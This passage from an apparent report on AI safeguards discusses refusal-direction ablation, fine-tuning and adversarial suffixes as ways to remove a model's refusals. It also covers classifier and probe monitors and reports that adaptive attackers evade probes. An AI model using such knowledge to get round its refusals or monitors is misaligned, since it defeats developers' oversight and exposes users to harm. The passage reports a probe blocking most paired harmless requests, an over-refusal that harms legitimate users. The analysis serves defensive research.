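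The study suggests that ablation and fine-tuning could differ as tests. In the unlearning experiments, the main difference among the 11 attacks was between the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers and the other nine. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also change weights, but they behaved much like some of the prompt attacks, so the attacks did not divide by whether they changed weights or activations. If directional ablation belongs with the other nine, it might help rank models by their vulnerability to prompts, while targeted fine-tuning gives a rough upper bound. The suffix in Qwen 1.8B gives some reason to expect this. But disturbing the activations did not clearly predict AISI's attack, and the correlations for refusal were weaker than those for unlearning. Someone would have to add ablation to a study like this one to find out.

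### What people with internal access could publish

A developer can run on its own closed models every test that Arditi and colleagues ran on open ones. It also has the base versions, which outsiders never see, and it can check when a behaviour appears, as Goel and colleagues did. An auditor could do the same work through the "de facto white-box" access described earlier.

The most useful result to publish would be how often one recent closed model refuses harmful requests before and after ablation, after deletion of an unrelated direction, after fine-tuning, and under strong prompt attacks, with tests of its other abilities each time. This would show whether the 2024 finding extends to closed models and whether ablation predicts anything about prompt attacks. Publishing the rates would give attackers very little. Even the direction would be useless to someone without access to the activations,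 and someone who stole the weights could compute a new one. Companies already publish related comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports cybersecurity test results with and without safeguards, and the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the tests only when the safeguards were off.

Independent auditors would make such results more credible, since a developer is more likely to publish a test that its model passed. But internal access doesn't guarantee an explanation. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that suppressing refusal features changed the wording of the refusal. They could not establish why the model had refused, largely because they traced the refusal back to parts of the activations that their features did not capture. The *Biology* article accordingly warns that using its methods and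 finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Safeguards outside the model

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can add classifiers that check requests and answers, so a user who gets past the model's trained refusal still has to get past them. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1% to compute. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on this work, the first stage uses a linear probe and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier.

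The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that testers sent more than 560,000 queries to a cascade of classifiers, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This standard is demanding for the attacker, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would not count. The cascade refused 0.036% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 2,800. These figures come from the developer.

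Probes and ablation use the same kind of information. A developer's probe reads a direction to detect harm, while someone with weight access ablates one to prevent refusal. An adversarial suffix that suppresses the refusal signal might still leave a separate harm signal for a probe to detect. But this defense is unreliable, because Kramár and colleagues found that their probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Probes trained on short inputs also failed on long ones, though new designs that respond to the most suspicious part of an input, instead of averaging over all of it, helped. Using probes and passing only uncertain cases to a language model missed fewer attacks than using the language model alone, and required the language model for under 10% of inputs.

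A probe can also block people with good reasons to ask. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. For a Llama model, a threshold that would catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in these pairs. The same probes separated harmful from harmless requests well when the subjects differed. Such a probe may therefore be poor at distinguishing a security researcher who wants to analyse a harmful instruction from someone who wants to carry it out.
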